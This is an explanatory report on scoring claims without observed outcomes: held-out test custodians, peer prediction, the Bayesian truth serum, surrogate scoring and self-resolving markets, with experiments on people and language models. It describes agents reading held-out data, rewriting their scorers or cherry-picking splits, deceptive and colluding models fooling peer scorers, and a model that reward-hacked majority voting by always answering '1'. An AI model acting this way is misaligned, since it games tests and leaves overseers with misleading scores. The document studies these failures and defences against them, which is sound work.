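The crudest way for an agent to cheat on a held-out test is to read the held-out data. It can also rewrite the program that calculates its score. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tests for both, and its software can block and record attempts to open the held-out files. An outside custodian can go further by keeping the data and the scoring program on a separate machine, so that the agent submits its estimate or code and gets back only a score.

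The custodian then has to limit the number of scores, and the limit should apply to each operator rather than each account. Agents still need some feedback while they work, so *AIRA_2* (2026) gives them extra validation data and keeps the original test data separate.

A less obvious trick is to try many splits and report the best one. Suppose a dataset of 2,000 cases shows an average effect of exactly zero. An agent that splits it at random 1,000 times has about a 94% chance of finding at least one split where the test half shows a significant gain. The training half then shows an equal loss, but the agent needn't report that. The custodian can prevent this by making the split before the agent sees any data. An agent can do the same with random seeds, the starting numbers that make one training run differ from another. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a contest for its agents in which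 a record counted only if the average result met a significance threshold, so a single lucky run was not enough.

None of this helps if the agent already knows the data. Fafchamps and Labonne say their method doesn't yet work for public datasets such as the US Current Population Survey, because nobody can be sure the researchers haven't looked at them. A language model may have learned results from public datasets in training, just as it may have learned the results of famous replications. *AIRA_2* acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of its agents' improvement comes from reasoning and how much from recall. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls tests for memorized data noisy and contested. An agent with web access can also look up the answer during the evaluation.

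The safest held-out data are therefore ones that nobody had collected when the model was trained. For a survey that runs every year, an agent could register its estimate now and the custodian could score it on next year's answers. This brings back some of the delay that held-out data were supposed to avoid, but it also tests whether the pattern lasts into another year, which a split of the old data can't do.

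## How can a report be scored when no outcome is ever observed?

Nobody will collect more data on most published claims, so the organizers have only people's opinions of each claim to work with. Peer methods score each opinion by how it relates to the others. Under certain assumptions, answering honestly gives a person the highest expected score.

Simply paying people to agree doesn't achieve this. Suppose half the claims in a field are true, and a reviewer who reads the paper judges a true claim "real" 85% of the time and a false one "real" 45% of the time, so that 65% of all verdicts are "real". Ana reads the paper on the school programme and decides the finding is not real. Her doubts lower the chance that Ben, who is reading the same paper, will say "real", but only from 65% to 54%. If the organizers pay Ana for matching Ben, she can expect to earn more by saying "real".

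### Turning a verdict into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this problem with a method called peer prediction. The figures above come from the paper's example about product ratings. Ana reports only her verdict. The organizers use Bayes' rule to turn it into a forecast of Ben's verdict, and they score that forecast with a proper scoring rule once Ben has reported. The forecast gives a 71% chance that Ben will say "real" if Ana says "real", and a 54% chance if she says "not real".

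| Ana's opinion | Expected Brier score if she says "real" | Expected Brier score if she says "not real" |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is real | 0.205 | 0.236 |
| The finding is not real | 0.280 | 0.249 |

Lower scores are better, so honesty is best in both rows. Ana doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the organizers' calculations. The method works with any strictly proper scoring rule, as long as different opinions lead to different forecasts of the peer's report.

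The reward for effort is small. If Ana says "real" without opening the paper, she expects a score of 0.231, and reading it improves this to 0.220. If reading takes an hour that she values at $20, the organizers would have to make each point of Brier score worth about $1,850 to compensate her. Her pay for saying "real" would then vary by about $780 depending on Ben's answer. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging her score over several peers, which removes some of this luck. Larger payments can also outweigh a conflict of interest, if the organizers know roughly how much Ana would gain from a false report.

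A bigger difficulty is that Ana and the organizers must share a common prior, agreeing that half the claims are true and that reviewers say "real" at those rates. Suppose Ana privately thinks only one claim in five is true. Even after deciding that the school finding is real, she sees only a 58% chance that Ben will agree. The organizers will forecast 71% if she says "real" and 54% if she says "not real". Since 54% is closer to her own estimate, she will say "not real" whatever she thinks of the paper. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the prior from past ratings, or asking reviewers for their own priors before they read.

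*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction to language models and instead takes the probabilities from a panel of experts. Each expert forecasts the other participants' answers with and without seeing Ana's. If her answer raises an expert's probability that Ben will say "not real" from 35% to 46%, she earns ln(0.46/0.35) = 0.27 when he says "not real" and loses 0.19 when he says "real".

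These methods guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria. If Ben says "real" about every paper, Ana should do the same, and under the original method her Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.083. Honest reviewers can expect 0.220, so two people who agree to say "real" without reading anything do much better. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), later research has tried to repair this weakness.

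### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Respondents still need a common prior, but the organizers don't have to know it. They ask each person for a verdict and for a prediction of the share of people who will give each verdict. The score has two terms:

Score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the person's answer, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second term sums over all possible answers j, where yⱼ is the person's own prediction of the share who gave answer j. The organizers choose the positive weight α.

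The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of people answer "real", and everyone predicted 25% for "real" and 75% for "not real", so those are also the geometric means of the predictions. Answering "real" earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and answering "not real" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, so the minority scores higher because it is larger than predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions. A prediction of exactly 40% earns zero, the highest possible score, and a prediction of 25% earns −0.05.

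This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do. In the earlier example, reviewers who judge the finding real expect 71% of their colleagues to say so, and the others expect 54%. Whatever Ana's opinion is, she can therefore expect the group to underestimate its support. With a large number of such reviewers, the first term comes out as follows:

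| | Share who say "real" | Earned by "real" | Earned by "not real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 85% | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| The claim is false | 45% | −0.30 | 0.38 |

If Ana judges the finding real, she gives it a 65% chance of being true, so she expects a score of 0.04 for saying "real" and −0.34 for saying "not real". If she judges it not real, she gives it a 21% chance and expects −0.19 for "real" and 0.15 for "not real". In a small group, her own answer would noticeably change the shares, so the argument would no longer be exact. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for small groups in 2012.

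When α is 1, all the respondents' scores add up to zero whatever they answer, so a group can't raise its total by colluding or by reading the papers carefully. A smaller α gives informative groups a positive total.

The geometric mean is also easy to push down. Suppose one person controls 10 of the 100 accounts and wants to raise the reward for "real". If those accounts predict that only one person in a million will say "real", the geometric mean falls from 25% to 7%, and the reward rises from 0.47 to 1.71. The ten accounts get terrible prediction scores, but their owner can abandon them. If the organizers accept no prediction below 1%, the reward rises to only 0.79.

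### Comparing answers across many claims

If the same people judge many claims, the organizers need neither the prior nor the predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed this in 2013 for yes-or-no answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version called correlated agreement. Ana gains a point if her verdict on a claim matches Ben's verdict on the same claim, and loses a point if it matches his verdict on a different claim. The organizers average this over all the claims that Ana and Ben both judged.

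| What the reviewers do | Matches on the same claim | Matches on different claims | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Ana always says "real", Ben is honest | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Both always say "real" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ana reverses her verdicts, Ben is honest | 37.5% | 45.5% | −0.08 |
| Both reverse their verdicts | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |

The penalty removes all credit for agreement that doesn't depend on the claim. With more than two answers, such as "no effect", "small effect" and "large effect", the organizers count two answers as a match if they occur together more often on the same claim than on different claims. The organizers have to know these frequencies or estimate them from the reports.

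The method assumes that no one can tell the claims apart without reading them. Suppose half the papers are in economics and half in psychology, and Ana and Ben agree to say "real" about economics and "not real" about psychology. Their answers will match on every claim but on only about half of the mismatched pairs, so they will score about 0.5, six times what they would score by reading the papers. Any feature on the front page would work equally well, so the organizers would have to score each field separately and hide the authors and the journal.

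Yuqing Kong's determinant method makes honesty the best policy whatever strategy Ben uses, provided that both use the same strategy on every claim. The organizers put the two reviewers' verdicts in a two-by-two table:

| | Ben says "real" | Ben says "not real" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says "real" | 46.25% | 18.75% |
| Ana says "not real" | 18.75% | 16.25% |

The determinant is the product of the two shares where the reviewers agree minus the product of the two where they disagree: 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. It would be zero if the verdicts were unrelated. The average payment is the square of the determinant. If Ana reverses 10% of her verdicts at random, the determinant shrinks by a factor of 0.8, to 0.032. Any other distortion multiplies it by a number between −1 and 1, so she can't increase the square. A distortion by Ben also multiplies it by a number in that range, which doesn't change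 Ana's best choice. If Ben's answers are unrelated to the claims, both reviewers earn nothing on average.

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) studied how many shared claims such a method needs. They considered payments whose average can't rise when someone distorts their reports and is zero when the reports are unrelated. With three or fewer shared claims, every such payment averages zero whatever the reviewers do. With four or five claims and yes-or-no verdicts, Kong's determinant is the only possibility, apart from changes of scale. Other methods become possible with six claims.

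Four claims are enough for the proof but too few for a useful score. The organizers divide them into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if Ana and Ben both call one claim "real" and both call the other "not real", −1 if they disagree on both claims in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two pair scores. Honest reviewers earn 0.0064 on average, but each payment is +1 or −1 about 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, so telling an honest reviewer from a random one would take thousands of batches. Aznag and colleagues derive the least noisy payment for any fixed number of claims, which uses all the claims together. With about 130 shared claims, the standard error of the determinant is about 0.02, or half its value in this example.

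The determinant can also miss information when there are more than two answers. If Ben can't tell small effects from large ones, the determinant of the three-by-three table is zero, even if both reviewers are good at recognizing claims with no effect. Aznag and colleagues propose a payment that avoids this problem. It is based on the quadratic scoring rule and uses a random number of claims, averaging at most three.

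Some limits apply to every peer method. If everyone reverses their verdicts, as in the last row of the table of strategies, the reports have exactly the same pattern of agreement as honest ones, so the organizers need some outside information to tell the two cases apart. Liu and Chen prove that if people can treat each claim differently, no method can make honesty strictly best regardless of what others do, because someone who knew Ben's verdicts could always do at least as well by repeating them. The usual guarantees therefore assume that each person follows one strategy throughout. An agent that is honest about everything except its own operator's claims breaks that assumption, and its good record on the other claims makes its false reports more credible.

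### Bonuses and rankings

Most of these guarantees concern average scores, which is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. But many organizers prefer to give a bonus for scores above a threshold, or to invite back only the top scorers. Zhang and colleagues point out that honesty may then no longer be the best choice.

One example is the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rare answers. In the school example, it would pay 1/0.65 = 1.54 for a match on "real" and 1/0.35 = 2.86 for a match on "not real". If Ben is honest, Ana averages 1.18 by being honest too and 1.00 by always saying "not real". But honesty earns her the top payment on only 16% of the claims, while always saying "not real" earns it on 35%. If only top payments count toward a bonus, she does better by always saying "not real", which she can do without reading the claims.

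Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance. A method has it if, for every possible score, honesty gives Ana at least as good a chance of reaching that score as any other strategy does. She will then prefer honesty whether she is cautious, reckless or interested only in a bonus. They find that none of the existing methods they examined has this property without strong assumptions about how people's opinions are related.

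One remedy is to use the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. If Ana scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, she has a 60% chance of winning. Her overall chance then depends only on her average score. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for people who dislike risk. The lottery makes the result much noisier, but the organizers can recover some precision by splitting the claims into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results.

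Zhang and colleagues' own method, enforced agreement, fixes the number of times each answer may appear. Suppose Ana has to call 65 of 100 claims "real". If she calls 80 "real", the organizers change 15 of those verdicts at random before comparing her list with Ben's. Saying "real" too often therefore gains her nothing, and the organizers can safely base payment on simple agreement. The proof covers only yes-or-no answers.

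Simple agreement can also work for rankings. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which reviewers rank claims and the organizers pay them for each pair that a peer puts in the same order. If Ana ranks four claims A, B, C, D and Ben ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs. Before anyone reads the papers, A is equally likely to be more or less credible than B, so Ana has no reason to side with a majority. Once she has read them and prefers A, she should expect a peer to prefer A too. Under these conditions honesty is stochastically dominant, meaning that an honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as any other ranking would. This holds even if some reviewers are much less reliable than others, and Ana has to report only her ranking rather than everything she knows.

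The condition fails if the claims don't start equal. If A comes from a famous laboratory, Ana may expect Ben to put it first even though she found B more convincing. Reviewers who all rank the claims in the order listed will agree on every pair, so the organizers should shuffle the list separately for each person. A ranking also contains no probabilities. It can show that the school finding is more credible than nine others, but all ten could still be false.

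### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

The methods so far measure how much one person's reports reveal about another's, which is different from accuracy. A surrogate scoring rule is designed to give each forecast, on average, the score it would have received against the truth. It uses an imperfect proxy with known error rates, such as the second trial described in the first section, which comes out "false" for 20% of true claims and "true" for 5% of false ones.

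Let S₁ be the score a forecast would get if the claim were true, and S₀ its score if the claim were false. Let e₁ be the proxy's error rate on true claims and e₀ its error rate on false ones. Liu and Chen give this formula:

Score if the proxy is "true" = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Score if the proxy is "false" = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The corrected scores are therefore:

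- (0.95 × 0.09 − 0.20 × 0.49) / 0.75 = −0.017 if the proxy is "true"
- (0.80 × 0.49 − 0.05 × 0.09) / 0.75 = 0.517 if the proxy is "false"

Although one of the two possible scores is negative, they average to the Brier score the report would get if the truth were known. If the claim is true, the proxy is "true" 80% of the time, and the average is 0.80 × (−0.017) + 0.20 × 0.517 = 0.09. If the claim is false, the proxy is "true" 5% of the time, and the average is 0.05 × (−0.017) + 0.95 × 0.517 = 0.49. Someone who believes the claim with probability 0.7 therefore no longer gains by reporting 0.575.

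The correction adds noise. The gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.40 to 0.53, and for this forecaster the variance roughly doubles. With a worse proxy that misses half the true claims and passes 30% of the false ones, the gap would be 2.0 and the variance about 29 times as large as when scoring against the truth. The organizers would need correspondingly more claims to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

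If there is no trial, another reviewer's verdict can serve as the proxy. Nobody knows that reviewer's error rates, but Liu and Chen show how to estimate the average rates from how often reviewers agree. Suppose 60% of claims are true, and reviewers say "real" for 85% of true claims and 45% of false ones. The organizers don't know any of this. They send each claim to three reviewers and see only that:

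- 69% of single verdicts are "real"
- both verdicts are "real" in 51.45% of pairs
- all three verdicts are "real" in 40.49% of triples

If the verdicts were unrelated to the claims, both verdicts would be "real" in only 0.69² = 47.6% of pairs. The extra agreement shows that the claims fall into two groups, and the organizers can calculate how often reviewers say "real" in each. The two rates add up to (0.4049 − 0.5145 × 0.69) / (0.5145 − 0.69²) = 1.30, and their product is 1.30 × 0.69 − 0.5145 = 0.3825, so the rates are 0.85 and 0.45. For the overall rate to be 0.69, the group with the 0.85 rate must contain 60% of the claims.

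This recovers the correct figures without any replications. When Ben's verdict is the proxy, Ana's forecast of 0.7 gets −0.06 if he says "real" and 0.94 if he says "not real". These scores again average 0.09 for true claims and 0.49 for false ones. If all the reviewers say "real" every time, the estimated error rates add up to 1, and the organizers give everyone zero.

The estimate needs a lot of data. The extra agreement here is only 3.8 percentage points, and with 300 claims and one pair of verdicts on each, its standard error is about 1.3 points. Liu and Chen's proof applies when there are many claims and many reviewers.

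The method also needs several assumptions, which *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) illustrates with replication. The claims must be of a similar kind, such as studies from one journal in a given period. Each reviewer must follow the same strategy on every claim. Given the truth about a claim, the reviewers' opinions must be independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The organizers must also know whether more or less than half the claims are true. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a case where 60% of claims are true and reviewers say "real" for 85% of true claims and 45% of false ones from a case where 40% are true and those two rates are swapped.

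Liu, Wang and Chen think that organizers will usually know whether more or less than half of the claims are true. In SCORE this would have been hard, because about half the papers replicated. An organizer who guessed wrong would reward the worst forecasters. One solution is to add claims with known answers until true claims are clearly in the majority.

### Markets that settle themselves

In all these methods people report separately, so nobody learns from anyone else. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that combines people's information and never needs an outcome. It works like this:

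1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The organizers pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, except for the last few, who get a flat fee.

Suppose Ana moves the forecast for the school claim from 0.50 to 0.70. In the replication market described earlier, she would gain 48.5 points if the claim replicated and lose 73.7 if it failed. Here the organizers weight this gain and loss by the probabilities in the last forecast. If the last forecast is 0.80, she earns 0.8 × 48.5 − 0.2 × 73.7 = 24.1 points, and if it is 0.40, she loses 24.8. If every forecaster repeats 0.50, no one improves on the previous forecast, so everyone but the last few earns nothing.

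If Ana reports honestly and later forecasters believe her, she should expect the last forecast to equal her own on average. If she expected it to be higher, she would already have raised hers. But she might exaggerate to pull the later forecasts toward her own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that her influence fades as people with independent information forecast after her, and that with enough of them she can't gain by exaggerating. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people come after them for this to hold.

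"The last few" forecasters may have to be a large group. With reviewers like those in the first example, the formula requires about 50 later forecasters to guarantee that Ana's expectation of the last forecast is within one percentage point of her own belief. To give each forecaster an even chance of being followed by 50 others, the market would need about a 1.4% chance of closing after each forecast. It would then need 73 people on average, far more than traded on a typical SCORE claim. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer people may be enough in practice. But the people on flat fees have no financial incentive to think carefully, and everyone else's pay depends on what those people forecast.

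Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues tested in 2021, is simpler. Two groups forecast the same question, and the organizers score each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If Ana thinks the other group is trying to be accurate and knows about as much as she does, her best guess at its median is her own estimate. But if she has found a mistake in the data that nobody else has noticed, she may give the claim a probability of 0.2 and still expect the other group's median to be 0.6. She would then expect to score best by reporting 0.6. Both groups can also settle on an obvious number such as 50%.

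Peer forecasts can supplement real outcomes as well as replace them. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) look for the combination of other people's forecasts that best fits the noisy results, and score each forecaster against it. This should remove much of the effect of luck in a small trial from the scores. They acknowledge that the method's complexity makes its incentives hard to analyse directly.

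### Mistakes that everybody makes

All these methods reward information that other people also have. They can correct for mistakes that reviewers make independently, but if the reviewers all make the same mistake, the methods can't distinguish their agreement from shared knowledge.

Suppose reviewers judge many claims like the earlier one about the ambitious head teachers. The programme works in 40% of cases, the head teachers explain the whole gap in 20%, and there is no real gap in the other 40%. Most reviewers overlook the head teachers, so they say "real" about 90% of the claims in the first two groups and 10% of those in the third. They therefore agree with each other in exactly the same pattern as reviewers with a 10% error rate would if 60% of the claims were true.

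Ana does notice the head teachers, so she gives those claims a probability of 0.1. Ben gives them 0.9. None of the claims is true, so against the truth Ana's Brier score is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.81. A surrogate scoring rule with error rates estimated from this crowd gives Ana an expected score of 0.81 and Ben 0.01. Collecting more verdicts would make the organizers more confident in this reversed ranking. Correct outside information could make the scoring worse. If the organizers knew that fewer than half of the claims were true, they would conclude that the reviewers had reversed their verdicts, and would penalize accurate forecasts of the other 80% of claims.

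The Bayesian truth serum can reward a minority that sees the flaw, but only if the minority is larger than people predicted. If reviewers predict that 5% will say "not real" and 10% do, that answer scores ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69. If Ana is the only one of a hundred reviewers to say it, it scores ln(0.01/0.05) = −1.61. In a self-resolving market she could lower the forecast, but she would lose points if later forecasters didn't see her reason and raised the forecast again. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market where traders can submit evidence with their forecasts, so Ana could explain about the head teachers. It warns, however, that the guarantees of peer prediction don't carry over directly when the same people trade and check each other's evidence.

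Liu, Wang and Chen note that no method can reliably get honest forecasts without access to the truth if people share side information that lets them coordinate their reports. This information can be as ordinary as the journal's reputation or a confident writing style, and reviewers can use it without conspiring. Ana keeps losing points for the flaws that only she finds, so she has a reason to stop looking for them.

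## Do these methods work on people and on AI models?

The guarantees behind peer methods assume that people work out which answers pay best. Real respondents may never see the scoring formula, or may find an easier way to earn the money. Only a few experiments have tested how respondents behave, and hardly any of these involved scientific claims.

### Honesty and coordination among people

The best-known use of the Bayesian truth serum is a survey of research misconduct, which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2012 as *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They asked academic psychologists in the US whether they had ever used any of ten dubious practices, and 2,155 replied. The researchers promised to donate to charity for each respondent. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on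 how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum. The control group's donation did not depend on their answers.

| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all the outcomes measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the hoped-for result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
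| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admission rates were higher in the truth serum group for nine of the ten practices. Nobody could check the answers, so the study's conclusion depends on the assumption that more admissions mean more honesty. That seems reasonable, since few people would confess to faking data if they hadn't. But the respondents were relying on a promise that honesty would be rewarded. They couldn't test the formula, so the same promise might have worked with a different one.

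In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had people play an online game in which they repeatedly saw a private signal, a type of candy, and were asked to report it. Players' pay depended on how their reports compared with other players' reports. They learned from their payments to coordinate on answers that carried no information, even in versions of the game where some of the uninformative equilibria did not exist or paid badly. When the researchers paid a flat amount instead, most players consistently told the truth.

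The peer payments did harm in this game because they gave people who would have been honest anyway a reason not to be. But reporting the candy truthfully took no effort. A reviewer who needs an hour to read a paper has little reason to do so for a flat fee, so the comparison might come out differently for scientific claims. An AI model in training is more like Gao's players than the psychologists, because it gets its score after every round and can adjust.

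The 2021 tests of reciprocal scoring by Karger and colleagues were more favourable. On questions with known answers, people whose pay depended on matching another group's forecasts were about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcomes. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate careful work. The researchers then used the method to estimate how many deaths various Covid-19 policies would prevent. Nobody can observe those numbers directly, so this test shows that forecasters can use the method on such questions, but not that their answers were right.

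### Prizes before any results

Replication Markets tried a peer method on real scientific claims. The organizers aimed to recruit 500 forecasters and advertised more than $100,000 in prizes in a post titled *help forecast study replication in this social science*. According to Liu and colleagues, they divided each monthly survey round into 30 batches of claims, ranked the respondents on each batch by surrogate score, and gave prizes to the top performers. The first round had 300 claims, or about ten per batch, and a ranking over so few claims depends heavily on luck. Paying only the top scorers also removes the guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy.

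The prizes seem to have kept people interested. Participation rose after Liu and colleagues started paying prizes, and some winners announced their awards on Twitter or their own websites. However, there was no comparison group without prizes.

Evidence that the scores identified good forecasters comes mostly from other subjects. Liu, Wang and Chen calculated surrogate scores for seven existing sets of human judgements without using the answers, and found that the scores came close to the participants' true average Brier scores. In one dataset, participants judged whether the prices of artworks exceeded a certain value. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that these experiments do little to distinguish the surrogate rules from rival peer methods, so they support peer scoring in general more than this particular formula. The participants also weren't trying to earn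 high surrogate scores.

Liu and colleagues had no outcomes for the replication claims themselves. When they gave more weight to survey respondents with good surrogate scores, the resulting forecasts correlated strongly with market prices. This is weak support, because plain survey averages already had a correlation of 0.85 with market prices in the four older forecasting projects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim much about whether they found the best experts. Researchers could now check the prizewinners' accuracy directly against SCORE's finished replications.

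The prizes also attracted cheating. In the eighth round, the organizers found that about a third of the surveys came from a coordinated attack. It would have changed some forecasts and some prizes, but by less than the organizers had feared.

### A small model scoring a larger one

The most detailed test on AI models is *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen. As in the earlier example with Ana and Ben, a participant scores well if its answer helps an expert predict the other participants' answers, but here the participants and the expert are all language models. The expert reads the participant's full argument, usually 300 to 1,000 words, as well as the final answer.

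The 37,079 questions came from existing tests in mathematics, science, law, medicine and other subjects. Qiu and colleagues used the tests' answer keys only to measure the results, not for the scoring.

In the main experiment, they first damaged a language model with 8 billion parameters (8B), the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. They trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate, and then tried to repair it:

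1. Four copies of the original 8B model answered each question. One of them had instructions to deceive.
2. An expert with only 0.135B parameters scored the answers.
3. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to a question with the lowest-scoring one, and collected 120,000 such pairs.
4. They trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. The usual alternative, asking a model to grade each answer directly, worked less well, both with the same 0.135B model and with a 7B model about 50 times its size.

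The result is impressive for such a weak scorer, but the task was easier than judging new scientific claims. The 8B model could produce the right answers before the researchers damaged it, so the training only had to restore them. Three of the four participants were also honest. The same training changed an undamaged model little, so there is no sign here that a model can learn something new from peer scores.

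A second set of experiments compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, with participants of up to 27B parameters. Peer scores distinguished the two even when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the size gap widened. Direct grading did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't follow the case has to rely on the witness, so a liar makes the juror's predictions noticeably worse. If the juror can work out the case alone, an honest witness and a liar make a similar difference, because neither adds much.

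They also found a similar pattern in a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

### When the scores pointed the wrong way

An honest answer can still be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues measured how well each kind of score correlated with whether an answer was correct. The participants were AI models with 0.5B to 8B parameters.

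| Size of the scoring model | Peer score | Direct grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to get lower peer scores than wrong ones, so an organizer who assumed that a better model makes a better scorer would have rewarded mistakes. The best result in the table came from direct grading by the 7B model.

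The paper attributes the low figures to a statistical artefact, since a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. That limit is real but fairly high. If the scores were bell-shaped and perfectly separated the better half of the answers from the worse half, the correlation would be about 0.80. The artefact also can't explain a negative correlation.

Averaging over whole subjects gave a better overall correlation between peer scores and accuracy, 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer scores therefore seem to work best where answers follow from a chain of reasoning. It is probably harder to reason out whether a finding about schoolchildren or shoppers will replicate.

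An expert's size is also a poor guide to how well it will detect deception. One table in the paper covers six experts and six participant models, and gives the share of questions on which an honest participant outscored a deceptive copy of itself (50% would be chance). Averaged over the participants, that share was 70% with a 0.36B expert, 58% with a 3B expert, and 74% and 62% with the two 7B experts. A small expert is therefore not always better, so organizers would have to test each expert on questions with known answers before using it.

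Peer scores can also fail when too many participants lie. In a group of four with a 7B expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36B expert, honest participants still generally scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion.

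### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A simpler way to train a model without an answer key is to have it attempt each problem several times and reward the attempts that match the most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared this method with others that reward a model for confidence. Under all of them, accuracy rose at first and later fell. The timing of the decline differed between methods and depended more on the original model than on engineering choices.

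He and colleagues explain that these rewards reinforce whichever answer the model already gives most often. This makes the model more accurate when that answer is usually right, but when it is wrong, using more attempts makes the reward less reliable. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The majority answer will be wrong 73% of the time with 9 attempts and about 98% of the time with 101.

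*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme failure. The researchers trained a 1.7B model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, apparently the maximum (one point for agreement and one for a readable format), while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model had learned to answer "1" to nearly every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them.

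The failure reinforces itself. An answer that happens to be common in one batch of problems earns rewards, so the model becomes more likely to give it for other problems. It then becomes the majority answer more often and earns more rewards. Once every attempt at a problem gives the same answer, all the attempts get the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from and stops changing.

The written reasoning can still look normal. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a model correctly solved an equation and found the two numbers it had to add, then gave a final answer that contradicted its working. Changing a short final answer is the easiest way to gain agreement because the rest of the text can stay the same.

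A better model makes the failure slower and milder. A 14B model's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%. Having another model grade the reasoning did not help the 1.7B model. With two such graders, its accuracy fell from 52.8% to nearly zero within 40 steps. In a writing task that rewarded confidence, the trained model ended up answering nearly every prompt with three dots.

Ye and colleagues found a remedy for this kind of collapse that needs no answer key. They let the reward change how the model reasons but not how it writes the final answer. On a range of tests, the 1.7B model averaged 35.2%, compared with 32.6% for majority voting at its best point and 35.6% for training with the real answers. But the remedy can't correct a model whose reasoning usually leads to the same wrong conclusion, because the majority will still be wrong.

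Training against majority votes also differs from the repair experiment in a way that may matter more than the formula. Qiu and colleagues collected all their scored answers before the final training began, so the model couldn't change its peers' answers as it learned. In majority voting, the peers are other attempts by the same model, so every update changes both the answers and the standard used to score them. The repair experiment therefore doesn't show that peer scores would still work if training also changed the peers' answers.

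### Why more questions can make it worse

Organizers usually want more claims, because averaging over them reduces noise. But more problems can destabilize training when a model learns from its own majority votes. He et al. found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. In the simplest version, each question has two possible answers, A and B. The model's preference on each question is the sum of a part specific to that question and a bias shared by all questions. With three attempts per question, the average push toward an answer that the model gives with probability p is p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

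Suppose the model gives answer A with probability 60% on half the questions and answer B with probability 60% on the rest. The push is 0.048 in each direction, so the effects on the shared bias cancel. If chance then raises the probability of A by 5 points on every question, the push toward A grows to 0.068 on the first half, where A is now at 65%, and the push toward B shrinks to 0.025 on the other half, where B is now at 55%. The shared bias moves further toward A, which widens the gap between the two pushes again.

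The bias stops growing once the model is more than about 79% confident. At 90%, for example, a small shift toward A weakens the push toward A and strengthens the push toward B.

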